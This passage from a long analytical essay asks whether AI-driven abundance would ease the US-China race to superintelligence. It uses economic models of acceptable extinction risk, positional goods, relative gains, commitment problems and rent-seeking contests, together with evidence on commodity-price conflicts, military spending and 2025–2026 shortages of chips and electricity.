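Wealth might also make people more careful with the technology that produces it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. The society should continue as long as

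δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the life that people can expect to lose, and the right side is the consumption that they gain. Jones, an economist at Stanford, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6 today.

Jones illustrates the rule with growth of 10 per cent a year, a deliberately high figure, and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, which he admits he made up. AI is then worth using until v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, because v(c) equals u(c) / (c × u′(c)), where u is utility and u′ is the value of a little more consumption. If utility is logarithmic, v takes 40 years and a 55-fold rise in living standards to get from 6 to 10, and by then there has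 been a 33 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. It then reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the expected loss would be 12 per cent of consumption from the start, more than the 10 per cent gained from growth, so nobody should use the AI at all.

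The claim that richer people should take fewer chances therefore holds only if the value of life rises with wealth, which happens when γ is 1 or more. If γ were 0.7, v would fall from 6 towards about 3.3 as people grew richer, and they should take more chances.

In his other model, Jones treats the danger as a single event. The AI either kills everyone at once or is safe from then on. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

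| γ | Growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, a year of life is worth 6 to an average American now and could never be worth more than 7. But longer lives do not lose their value as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate, people would be trading one risk of dying for another, and the limits on acceptable risk in Jones's model would rise to more than a quarter.

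Someone who puts great weight on longer lives can therefore agree with Jones about wealth and still want to take large risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people already alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For anyone who agrees, AI's promised benefits are a reason to build it sooner.

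The caution in Jones's model also comes from wealth that people already have. The poorest people gain most from growth, so he expects them to be more willing to risk their lives for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society would behave more carefully if it could collect more of the wealth from AI before AI becomes dangerous. In a follow-up paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger was justified in most of the cases he considered, even without counting the welfare of future generations. If governments followed the reasoning in his model, China, where average consumption is much lower than in the United States, should be more willing to gamble on superintelligence, but there is little public sign that it is.

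### What abundance does to a race

Jones models a society that decides alone, but his values can also show how growth would affect two rivals in Roussel and colleagues' model of pausing or racing. In this example, the two states are evenly matched and racing carries the original 15 per cent risk of disaster. The winner gets 90 per cent of the world's wealth and the loser gets the rest. A disaster means extinction, which counts as a loss of 6 on Jones's scale.

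| | Total wealth stays the same | Total wealth grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1** | Pause if at least 79 per cent sure that the rival will | Pause if at least 19 per cent sure |
| **γ = 2** | Race whatever the rival does | Pause whatever the rival does |

Growth has a large effect here even though the loser keeps a tenth of the larger total, because a disaster would destroy the growth along with everything else. Each state can do very well without winning, and both have more to lose if either is careless.

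The effect depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If a government believed racing was just as fast but carried only a 1 per cent risk, then with γ at 1 it would race even against a paused rival, despite the thousandfold growth, but with γ at 2 it would still pause. In this model a pause always ends in a safe superintelligence, so the states give up none of the abundance by waiting. A state that expected a pause to last decades or become permanent would have more reason to race.

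### A deal before the winner is known

Abundance can restrain the rivals only if they expect it before they decide whether to race. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that getting a slightly bigger slice would matter less "if decision-makers knew what was coming". They also think that the best time for a deal is before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise that, if it won the race to superintelligence, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might agree, because anyone with a γ above 0 would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. A country that thought it was likely to win would want a bigger guarantee, but it would have the same reason to prefer certainty.

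The opportunity disappears once one country has superintelligence, because the winner then gains nothing by sharing. Each country would have to commit to sharing beforehand, and it is far from clear how a promise could bind a state that had just become the most powerful in history. Drexler also leaves security largely to later work, though he believes countries with very unequal resources could still be safe from each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict, but warns that the same growth could make states afraid of being overtaken.

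Governments also find it hard to believe in abundance. In his 2018 talk, Drexler complained that there was no overlap between the technologies that physics and engineering allow and those that officials find credible. He didn't expect officials to plan for a thousandfold expansion. He proposed that experts from rival countries meet unofficially, start from milder assumptions such as cheap solar power and widespread automation, and work out policies that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. When events made the old assumptions untenable, governments would have draft agreements ready, and each would know that the others knew it was better to cooperate. That shared knowledge matters because, as Baliga and Sjöström's game showed, private doubts about a rival can start a race that almost nobody wants.

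Waiting for events to convince governments is a problem because the same events are likely to show them who is ahead. In 2018, few governments expected superintelligence, and any of them could have thought it might lose. By September 2026, Trump was claiming that the United States already led. A president who believes his country is ahead has less use for a guaranteed share than one who does not yet know whether his country will win.

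## Why power and rank stay scarce

A country guaranteed a share of thousandfold growth might still refuse to come second, because growth lets both countries consume more but does not create another first place. The economist Fred Hirsch examined this limit in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a study of why growth had left rich societies so dissatisfied. He separated the material economy, where better methods keep raising output, from the positional economy, where they can't.

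### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Hirsch never gave a short definition of a positional good. Drawing on his examples, *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) defines it as a scarce good whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some of the limits are physical, since nobody can paint another Rembrandt or add another coastline. Others are social. A status symbol stops conferring status once everyone has one, and each tourist who finds an undiscovered beach helps to spoil it for the next. Hirsch's main example of crowding was the suburb, where families move to be near the country but lose that nearness when another suburb is built beyond theirs.

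The economist Robert Frank uses the term "positional goods" for goods whose value depends heavily on comparison with others, such as a fancy suit. But the owner of a house by the sea may care only about the sea. Tyssedal argues that a fixed supply is enough to cause wasteful competition, even among people who have no interest in status. The same is true of power. Only one government can have the strongest army, whether it wants it because it enjoys being first or because it can think of no other way to be safe.

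Tyssedal imagines ten people competing for three good jobs, which go to the three with the most education. The same three get the jobs if all ten study for two more years, or if the gaps in education shrink but the order stays the same. If all ten have equal education, employers must choose in some other way, but there are still only three jobs.

Compute works in the AI race roughly as education does in this example. If every developer doubles its computing power, their ranking stays the same. An agreement to cap compute could save a lot of money, but still only one developer could be first. Developers would probably compete harder over algorithms, staff and stolen research instead, as the naval powers turned to cruisers after 1922.

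Tyssedal has since published *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026), subtitled "Why AI Cannot End Scarcity and Implications for AI Risk". Hirsch's idea is a good reason to think that AI cannot end scarcity, though AI might relieve more of it than he would have expected. A fixed supply matters only if there is no good substitute, and AI could provide some substitutes. A virtual beach or a perfect copy of a painting might satisfy someone who only wants to look at it, but not someone who wants to own the original. In *A conversation I've heard never*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the winners of an imagined AI economy sell virtual cabins while buying up the real ones. People could also show off with things that took human time to make, since machines can't multiply human time.

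People can make rank somewhat less scarce by inventing new rankings. Someone who will never be good at chess can take up cooking, and a company that trails in AI models may lead in robots. It is harder to opt out of competition for military power, because a state can't ignore a neighbour's army the way it can ignore a low ranking in chess.

### Whether everyone can be safe

If safety depends on being stronger than everyone else, it is as scarce as first place. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco came close to this view in 1988. He argued that states with no authority above them worry that today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so they ask who will gain more from a deal as well as whether they will gain. He wrote a state's utility as

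U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k is how much it cares about the gap.

Suppose a deal on AI would bring country A a gain of 4 and country B a gain of 10, and A values the deal at its own gain minus k times the gap between the two gains. If k is 1, the deal is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to A, so A refuses it. A refuses whenever k is above two-thirds. Multiplying both gains by a thousand does not change that threshold, so abundance would not make A accept. B could win A's agreement by giving it 3, so that each gained 7.

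Concern about gaps can also put the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, each rival got 4 from mutual restraint, while one that raced alone got 3 and left the other with 0. If k is above a third, racing alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Grieco's evidence came from trade. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), he traced disputes over rules agreed in 1979 to European worries that the United States would gain more from them.

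His equation does not explain why a state would care about the gap. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the reason is the constraints states face, not their preferences. An unequal deal is dangerous if the partner could use its extra gain to attack successfully, but the same state can accept the same deal if war would be too damaging to consider. Few Belgians now worry about how much Germany gains from trading with them, though they had reason to in the early twentieth century.

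Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, argued that gaps in gains also matter less when there are more states. Suppose ten countries each want to keep up with the average of the others. If A gains 4 from a deal and B gains 10, the other nine countries have gained about 1.1 on average, so A has moved ahead of that average. The argument applies less if the United States and China care mainly about each other.

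Some political scientists think the debate over absolute and relative gains is badly framed. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the division of a disputed good is always relative, and any benefits that follow from an agreement are a separate dividend. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing border, which China had largely imposed in 1962. India got less than it wanted, and the goodwill that followed did not change that. Similarly, a country might receive an enormous dividend from an AI agreement while giving up, perhaps permanently, its say over how the most powerful systems are used.

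Other realists, who share Grieco's view that states must look after themselves, replied that everyone who wants security can share it. Randall Schweller contrasted security with prestige and leadership, which lose their meaning if everybody has them.

This reply fails if striking first gives a large enough advantage, as James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two equal rivals are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If they have even chances of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so any division that gives both at least 40 keeps the peace. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 55 per cent, an attack is worth 45, and an even split still satisfies both. But if it raises the chance to 80 per cent, an attack is worth 70, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much. Peace is possible only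 if the chance is 60 per cent or less, because above that the expected gain from striking first exceeds the 10 lost by fighting.

Growth does not move that limit either, as long as a war costs the same proportion of what is at stake. The size of the gain from a surprise attack matters instead. Power is therefore always positional, but security becomes positional only when attack is easy enough. The Washington treaty, for example, kept the three largest navies in the same order but let them all feel safer by limiting bases in the Pacific.

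### Promises from a future winner

An equal division that would satisfy both sides today may not last if one of them is about to become much stronger. Powell (1996) argued that war becomes more likely as the existing division moves away from what each side could expect to get by fighting. When the two are close, neither side would gain enough by fighting to make up for its losses. If a country built superintelligence, what it could expect to get by fighting would very quickly become much larger than its existing share.

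Suppose that A and B have equal armies, but B will have superintelligence next year. They are dividing an income of 10 this year and 90 in total afterwards. A war costs each side 5 per cent of the income still to come, and the winner takes everything. If A attacks now, it can expect 50 − 5 = 45. If it waits, B can give it at most all 10 of this year's income. After that, A would have only a one in ten chance of winning a war, so fighting would be worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 to it, and B need not offer it more than 4.5. A can therefore expect at most 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 from waiting, and does better to attack now.

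Both sides know that an even split would give each 50, more than either can expect from a war. B would sign such an agreement today, but once it is dominant it can cut A's share to 4.5, and A won't be able to stop it. This is a commitment problem, which Fearon counted among the main reasons why states that understand each other perfectly may still fight. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) connected it to large, rapid shifts in power.

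A promise of plenty helps only in some cases. The table shows what A can expect if the later income stays the same or grows a thousandfold.

| | A attacks now | A waits and could still fight later | A waits and becomes defenceless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No growth** | 45 | 14.5 | 10 |
| **Growth whether or not there is a war** | 40,500 | 4,510 | 10 |
| **Growth only if there is no war** | 45 | 4,510 | 10 |

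If the growth will happen with or without a war, it gives A a much stronger reason to attack. If a war would prevent the growth, A should wait, as long as A can still do B some harm later. A country that expects to become completely defenceless lacks that protection and must rely on the winner's generosity.

B might not need to be very generous. In the bottom row, a defenceless A does better to wait if it expects at least 35 of B's 90,000, or about 0.04 per cent. Even a one in 20 chance that B will hand over 1 per cent of its income is enough. This is the best reply to the commitment problem, and it works well for a country that mainly fears poverty. It works much less well for one that fears occupation or a foreign power choosing its government, because more income would not make up for either.

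The United States faced this difficulty when it alone had the atomic bomb. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviets would have had to trust the United States to keep its offer until the controls were working, and the Americans were unwilling to give up their advantage in exchange for a promise to accept controls later.

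### Why a bigger prize can mean a harder race

A larger prize can make matters worse even if rivals don't expect a war. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a model in which two players compete for a prize worth V, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend x, one more unit raises a player's chance of winning by about 1/(4x), which is worth V/(4x). Each player gains by spending more until that value falls to 1, the cost of the extra unit. Each therefore spends a quarter of the prize, V/4.

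| | Each player spends | Each can expect after paying |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize of 100** | 25 | 25 |
| **Prize of 1,000** | 250 | 250 |
| **Prize of 1,000, with 900 shared equally in advance** | 25 | 475 |

When the prize grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the players spend ten times as much competing for it. In both cases they spend half the prize between them, and both would be better off if they split it and spent nothing. If they share 90 per cent of the larger prize in advance, they compete only for the remaining 100, and each spends 25 again. The part of the prize that depends on winning therefore drives the race, however rich the players become.

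With five players, each spends 16 to compete for a prize of 100, so together they spend 80 per cent of its value, compared with 50 per cent when there are two players. Spending also rises if a small advantage in spending improves the odds of winning by more. If outspending a rival two to one gives odds of four to one instead of two to one, two players each spend half the prize's value, and together they spend all of it.

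Tullock's calculation counts every unit of the prize equally, which is a fair approximation for a company with many shareholders but fits a cautious government less well. γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If γ is 1, growth would not make such a government race harder, and if γ is higher, growth would make it race less.

Sharing the wealth also leaves the players competing for power and rank. If being first were worth another 200 in influence, each player would spend 75 even with 900 shared in advance, because 300 would still depend on winning. If two governments care mainly about who will be in charge, an agreement that divides only the money could therefore leave most of the race in place.

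### Safety for the weaker side

Drexler believes that a stable defence is possible even between countries with very unequal resources. If he is right, the winner of a race would have much less power over the loser, and the loser would not have to rely on the winner's generosity.

Whether abundance makes a weaker country safer depends on the kind of defence. Suppose total resources have grown a thousandfold, and one country has 900 units while the other has 100. If each spends a tenth of its resources, the stronger country has 90 units of attack against 10 units of defence, so the weaker one is safe only if each unit of defence can stop nine units of attack. If the weaker country spent 30 per cent instead, each unit would need to stop three. These ratios would have been the same before the growth, when the countries had 0.9 and 0.1 units, because growth multiplies attack and defence equally.

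Growth does help if a defence needs a fixed amount of resources, however much the attacker spends. Suppose a country could protect its people from engineered diseases by spending 5 units of resources on air filters, vaccines and stores of food. A country with only 0.1 units couldn't do this, but it would be easy for one with 100. Nuclear deterrence works in a similar way. France can deter far larger countries with a few submarines, because it needs only enough surviving warheads to make an attack disastrous for the attacker.

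A defence of this kind might not hold against superintelligence. A system that could find submarines or disable warheads would remove the deterrent, and Katzke and Futerman expect a state to fear this before its rival's system is finished. The weaker country would also need its defences in place before the gap opened, when it might not know what it was defending against. If the defences depended on AI, the country would have to trust AI that it had bought or copied from a stronger rival, or had built itself with fewer resources. Finally, the defences would have to look defensive, because a network of drones that could also invade would alarm the stronger side, whatever its owner intended.

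Drexler's proposal is therefore a reason to develop defences and share them early, but it gives little reason to expect a frightened government to stop racing now, because nobody can show that such defences exist.

### How decisive a lead would be

All these problems would shrink if the first developer of superintelligence gained only a modest advantage. In Tullock's contest, if the winner got 60 out of 100 and the loser 40, only 20 would depend on winning, and each player would spend 5 instead of 25. A modest shift in power would also leave less for a stronger side to take back later.

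*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay on Substack, argues that the first company to reach AGI will not gain a monopoly. It blames the belief in such a monopoly on overspending, inflated share prices and arms-race rhetoric, but accepts that the race and its dangers are real. It cites, as an example, a company filing that estimates a total market of $28.5 trillion, about 80 per cent of it in business applications. Since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on information technology and software, the essay infers that the company expects the rest to come from replacing office workers' wages.

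If three companies offered equally good artificial accountants, they would undercut each other until the price was near the cost of running them, and most of the savings would go to their customers. The first company to build one could keep much of the savings only until the others matched it. But this argument is about profits, and a government can benefit from a weapon without selling it. A few months without competition might matter more to an army than to an accounting firm.

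A lead of a few months matters more when the technology is improving faster. If one developer is always six months ahead of another and AI systems double in capability every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, because AI is doing much of the research, the leader's are 64 times as capable. People who agree on the length of the lead can therefore disagree about its importance, depending on whether they expect gradual progress or a sudden acceleration. Followers may shorten the lead by copying published methods, hiring staff or stealing models, all of which become harder if the leader stops releasing its best work.

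The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent for a lead in a decisive technology. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years and did not use that monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, so a large lead need not become permanent. But the United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviets could continue work in places the Americans couldn't easily reach. A superintelligence that could find and disable a rival's computers might turn a much shorter lead into lasting control.

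Even a short lead can be dangerous if the leader knows it will be short. The leader then expects to lose ground and has the same reason to act early that A had when B was about to overtake it. During the American nuclear monopoly, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. His reasoning depended on the monopoly being temporary, since the threat would lose most of its force once the Soviets had their own bomb.

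## Whether less scarcity has meant less competition

The case that abundance would calm rivals has so far rested on calculations about a future world. Economists have tested part of it by studying real conflicts in places that suddenly became richer or poorer for reasons beyond their control.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Colombia's civil war began in the 1960s with a communist insurgency. It later drew in right-wing paramilitaries, which landowners and drug barons organised to fight the guerrillas. Colombia also exports coffee and oil, whose prices depend mostly on world markets. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, treated changes in those prices as a natural experiment. A coffee-growing town has no influence over the world price of coffee. So if the price falls and violence rises more there than in towns that grow none, the lost income is probably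 the reason.

The study covers about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. A 2008 draft by Dube and Vargas gives these effects, compared with places that did not produce the commodity:

| | Change in world price | Effect on violence in the average producing municipality |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee** | Fell 68 per cent, 1997–2003 | Guerrilla attacks up 4 per cent, paramilitary attacks up 7, clashes up 8, casualties up 6 |
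| **Oil** | Rose 137 per cent, 1998–2005 | Paramilitary attacks up 13 per cent, and up 27 per cent in municipalities that transported the oil |

Violence got worse both when coffee became cheaper and when oil became more expensive, because of who received the money and how easily armed men could take it. Growing coffee takes a lot of labour, so rural wages fell when the price collapsed, and the guerrillas and paramilitaries recruited from the same workers. Oil employs few people but brings tax revenue to town governments, and the mayors of six oil towns let one paramilitary group control more than half of their budgets. Thieves also drilled many holes in the main pipeline.

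Dube and Vargas based their predictions on a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, in which workers choose between a job and stealing from people who have one. Suppose a region has 100 workers who can each earn a wage of 1, and its wells and mines bring in another 100. Fighters steal a share of all this income equal to 2 per cent times the square root of their number, so each new fighter adds less to the share than the last. Workers will join until fighting pays no better than working. That happens at 16 fighters, when the region earns 184, of which 84 is wages. The fighters take 8 per cent of this, or 0.92 each, and a worker who keeps his job also has 0.92 left after the thefts.

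| Wage | Income from wells and mines | Number of fighters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 |
| 1 | 200 | 36 |
| 2 | 200 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 16 |

The last row shows Drexler's thousandfold growth, which leaves the amount of fighting unchanged because wages and the wealth that others can seize grow equally fast. Abundance reduces fighting in this model only if wages rise faster than that wealth. If AI did most of the work and the income went to whoever owned the machines, the model would predict more fighting over the machines.

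Some other explanations fit the Colombian evidence less well. Satellite images showed no extra coca, the raw material for cocaine, in the coffee region, which counts against the idea that farmers had switched to it from coffee. Nor is the violence in the oil areas well explained by the government hiring paramilitaries to guard the oil, because massacres and attacks on infrastructure also rose there, and guards would have had little reason to commit them. The pattern held for other exports. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more. But comparing towns can't show how prices affected violence in the country as a whole, since some of the fighters may have moved from one town to another.

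### Mines in Africa

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This mine is mine!*, applied the same method to a whole continent. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded which squares had mines for any of 14 minerals, and which had fighting, riots or attacks on civilians, from 1997 to 2010. They then compared conflict in each mining square between years when the world price of its main mineral was higher and years when it was lower, allowing for anything that affected the whole country that year.

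When the price rose by one standard deviation, the chance of violence in a mining square increased from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent. Economic growth in countries such as China and India contributed to this violence by raising demand for minerals. That demand drove most of the rise in mineral prices over the period, and Berman and colleagues estimate that the price boom could account for 14 to 24 per cent of the average level of violence across African countries.

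Armed groups fight over mines and also use the money from them to fight elsewhere. Rebel groups that captured a mining area then fought about three times as much as before. In the Ituri district of Congo, a mining company gave money and transport to a rebel group that controlled the area where it wanted to look for gold. Violence was mainly linked to foreign-owned mines, but the link was weaker where the companies operated in the least corrupt countries or followed codes of social responsibility. AI developers also use their revenue to keep competing, since the money from one model pays for the chips to train the next.

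*Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* (Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, 2020) pooled 46 studies that used price changes in this way. Across all commodities combined, higher prices had no effect on conflict. But higher crop prices reduced it, while higher prices for oil, gas and minerals that people can dig by hand, such as diamonds in riverbeds, increased it. Blair and colleagues estimate that a 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent.

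The evidence is firmest for oil. The result for crops depends on the statistical method, and a method that allows the true effect to differ between places finds a smaller reduction in conflict, which could be due to chance. Some of the difference between places comes from how people farm. Higher banana prices, for example, led to more conflict only where large plantations grew the bananas. The average effect for commercial mines was close to zero, so the African result may not hold elsewhere, though that average comes from only four estimates.

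These are civil wars, in which a poor man can join a militia because he can't find better-paid work. Governments don't go to war for that reason, so the wage half of the argument applies poorly to rival states. The other half applies better, since states can also seize wealth from each other.

### Peace among rich countries

Rich countries rarely fight one another, and most political scientists say this is because most of them are democracies. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke, 2007) argues that economics explains it better. Modern wealth comes mostly from skills and investment, which an invader can't easily take, so conquest is less profitable than when wealth came from land. Open financial markets also let a government show that it is serious about a dispute by doing something that scares off investors, which does less damage than fighting. Finally, countries with similar interests have less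 to quarrel about.

Gartzke's work suggests that growth ends some kinds of competition between states but helps them pay for others. He compared pairs of countries over the decades after the Second World War and found that democracy no longer seemed to reduce conflict once he accounted for development, open markets and similar interests. Two years earlier, in a report for the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, he had called economic freedom about 50 times more effective than democracy at reducing violent conflict. He expected development to reduce fights between neighbours over territory, but also to make it easier for countries to use force far from home in disputes over policy and influence.

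Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, showed that Gartzke's result depended on leaving out certain communist countries and the years before 1966, adding controls for region, and handling the passage of time wrongly. A later paper, *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, tested whether Gartzke's economic factors were strong enough to account for the peace between democracies. Only financial openness was, and only in the 1980s under one of the two ways of classifying countries as democratic.

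The political scientist Michael Mousseau offered a different economic explanation, which stressed economies where people rely on contracts with strangers instead of on family or patrons. *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* (2013) reports his finding that no two countries with such economies had fought a fatal conflict in the modern era. Dafoe did not find it compelling, and Bruce Russett, another defender of the democratic peace, also challenged it.

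Most of this argument is about whether democracy explains the peace, so wealth might still help even if Gartzke's critics are right. Peace also causes prosperity, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that growth will calm the AI race. Countries that don't expect a war invest more and open their markets. And wealth didn't prevent war in 1914, when the European powers were rich by the standards of the time and had invested heavily in one another's economies.

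### Military spending in a richer world

World military spending fell from 6 per cent of output in 1960 to 2.2 per cent in 2017, according to HumanProgress, a Cato Institute project that collects evidence of improving living standards. But Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* points out that total spending roughly tripled after inflation. Spending per person has stayed about the same since 1960, while average incomes have roughly tripled.

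As countries grew richer, governments spent a smaller share of income on arms, but they did not cut the total amount. The falling share is a poor measure of fear because the end of the Cold War also lowered it, and Soviet poverty did much to end the Cold War.

The share of world output spent on the military has since begun to rise. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the most widely used figures, put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of output. It was the eleventh yearly increase in a row and the highest total SIPRI has recorded. Spending grew by 41 per cent between 2016 and 2025, while its share of output rose from 2.2 to 2.5 per cent, which implies that the world economy grew by roughly a quarter. As the world grew richer, governments therefore spent a larger share of its output on arming against each other.

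| | Spending in 2025 | Change since 2016, after inflation | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $954 billion | up 11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| **China** (estimate) | $336 billion | up 62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| **Germany** | $114 billion | up 118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| **Japan** | $62 billion | up 61% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| **Poland** | $47 billion | up 207% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
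| **Taiwan** | $18 billion | up 59% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Economic growth does not necessarily make countries feel safer. The table shows that China devotes no more of its economy to the military than it did in 2016, but because that economy has grown, its armed forces get 62 per cent more money. SIPRI attributes Japan's build-up to its worries about China and North Korea, and Japan's military burden is now its heaviest since 1958. Two countries whose economies grow at different speeds can come to fear each other even if neither government changes its policy.

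Poland and Germany also became richer over the decade, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains their military spending better than their incomes do. American spending fell in 2025 mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year, not because tensions had eased. Tight budgets helped produce the naval treaty of 1922 and the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and 1990s, and growth weakens that reason for restraint.

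### How fear of a shortage creates one

AI developers compete for inputs, mainly chips, memory and electricity, and their fear of a shortage can cause one. Suppose a factory makes 100 chips a year and two buyers need 40 each. If both worry about next year's supply and order 20 extra to store, the orders total 120 and the factory can't fill them. Both buyers then conclude that they were right to worry. Because chips soon go out of date, neither would have paid to store them if it had been sure that the other would order only what it needed.

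Rationing makes this worse by rewarding buyers who order more than they need. Suppose the two buyers really do need 60 chips each, and the factory divides its 100 chips in proportion to their orders. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 120 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. If both order 120, each gets 50 again, but the factory has orders for 240 chips when the buyers need 120. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this "rationing game" in 1997 as one reason small changes in demand cause large swings in orders.

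A manufacturer that believes inflated orders builds too much. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in 2001 after orders it had counted on disappeared. If a manufacturer doesn't believe the orders, it builds too little, and the shortage lasts longer. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, so manufacturers have to guess demand early, and those that have lived through a glut will be cautious.

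Threats of a cut-off have the same effect. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, rushed to build up its stocks before American restrictions stopped its main suppliers in September 2020. One of its chairmen, Eric Xu, later blamed the sanctions for panic buying across the industry. He had an interest in saying so, and the pandemic also disrupted supply and demand. But companies that had seen Huawei lose its suppliers had a new reason to keep more in stock.

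#### Memory and electricity in 2026

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which can feed them data quickly. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of it, in factories that could otherwise make ordinary memory for phones and computers. A gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so when one chip maker buys more, less memory is left for everyone else.

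In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for as many as 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips). Press estimates put this amount at about 40 per cent of the world's output. Other buyers hurried to secure supplies. In December Micron said it could meet only between half and two-thirds of the demand from some of its main customers, and announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. TrendForce, a market research firm, first expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by more than half in the first quarter of 2026, then raised its forecast to over 90 per cent.

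It is hard to say how much of this was hoarding, because AI companies did need far more memory than before. Memory makers had also lost billions of dollars in a 2023 glut, which gave them a reason to expand slowly whatever their customers told them.

Electricity gives a clearer measure. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states in the eastern United States and Washington, D.C., power stations receive payments for promising to be available when demand is high. The price was about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329, the highest the rules allowed, for the year after that. An auction in December 2025 for the year starting in June 2027 also reached the price ceiling, and still fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve that PJM wanted. Data centres accounted for much of the growth in expected demand.

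Not all of that expected demand was real. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same data centre, and some ask for more than they need to hold a place in the queue. A place had been almost free at AEP Ohio, a utility around Columbus, until 2025, when it began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they asked for, whether or not they used it. Requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13, though some of the withdrawn projects may have been genuine ones that couldn't afford the commitment.

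Requiring buyers to pay for whatever they order could help with other inputs too, since it gives them less reason to exaggerate their needs. It does less to discourage a rich buyer that truly wants to stockpile. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, charges customers to reserve places on its production schedule. By the end of 2025 it had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, enough to fill its factories for several years. A company can also have plenty of one input and lack another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he might have chips sitting in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in.

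### Whether cheaper AI calms the race

While the inputs became harder to get, the product became far cheaper. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of about 50-fold. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, although the race should have slowed if scarcity of AI itself drove it.

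Part of the answer is that lower prices can increase total spending. If the price falls to a fiftieth and people use 60 times as much, they spend 20 per cent more. Prices also fall only for a fixed level of ability. Matching last year's leader costs less every month, but developers at the front of the field are competing to lead, and that costs more. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, or roughly 80 times in five years. A company that is content to follow can already stop racing and use somebody else's model, as most companies do. The ones that keep building want to lead, which falling prices don't make easier.

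DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Investors thought AI developers would need fewer chips as a result, so Nvidia, which makes most of the chips they use, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Within two weeks Alphabet announced that it would invest about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 spending.

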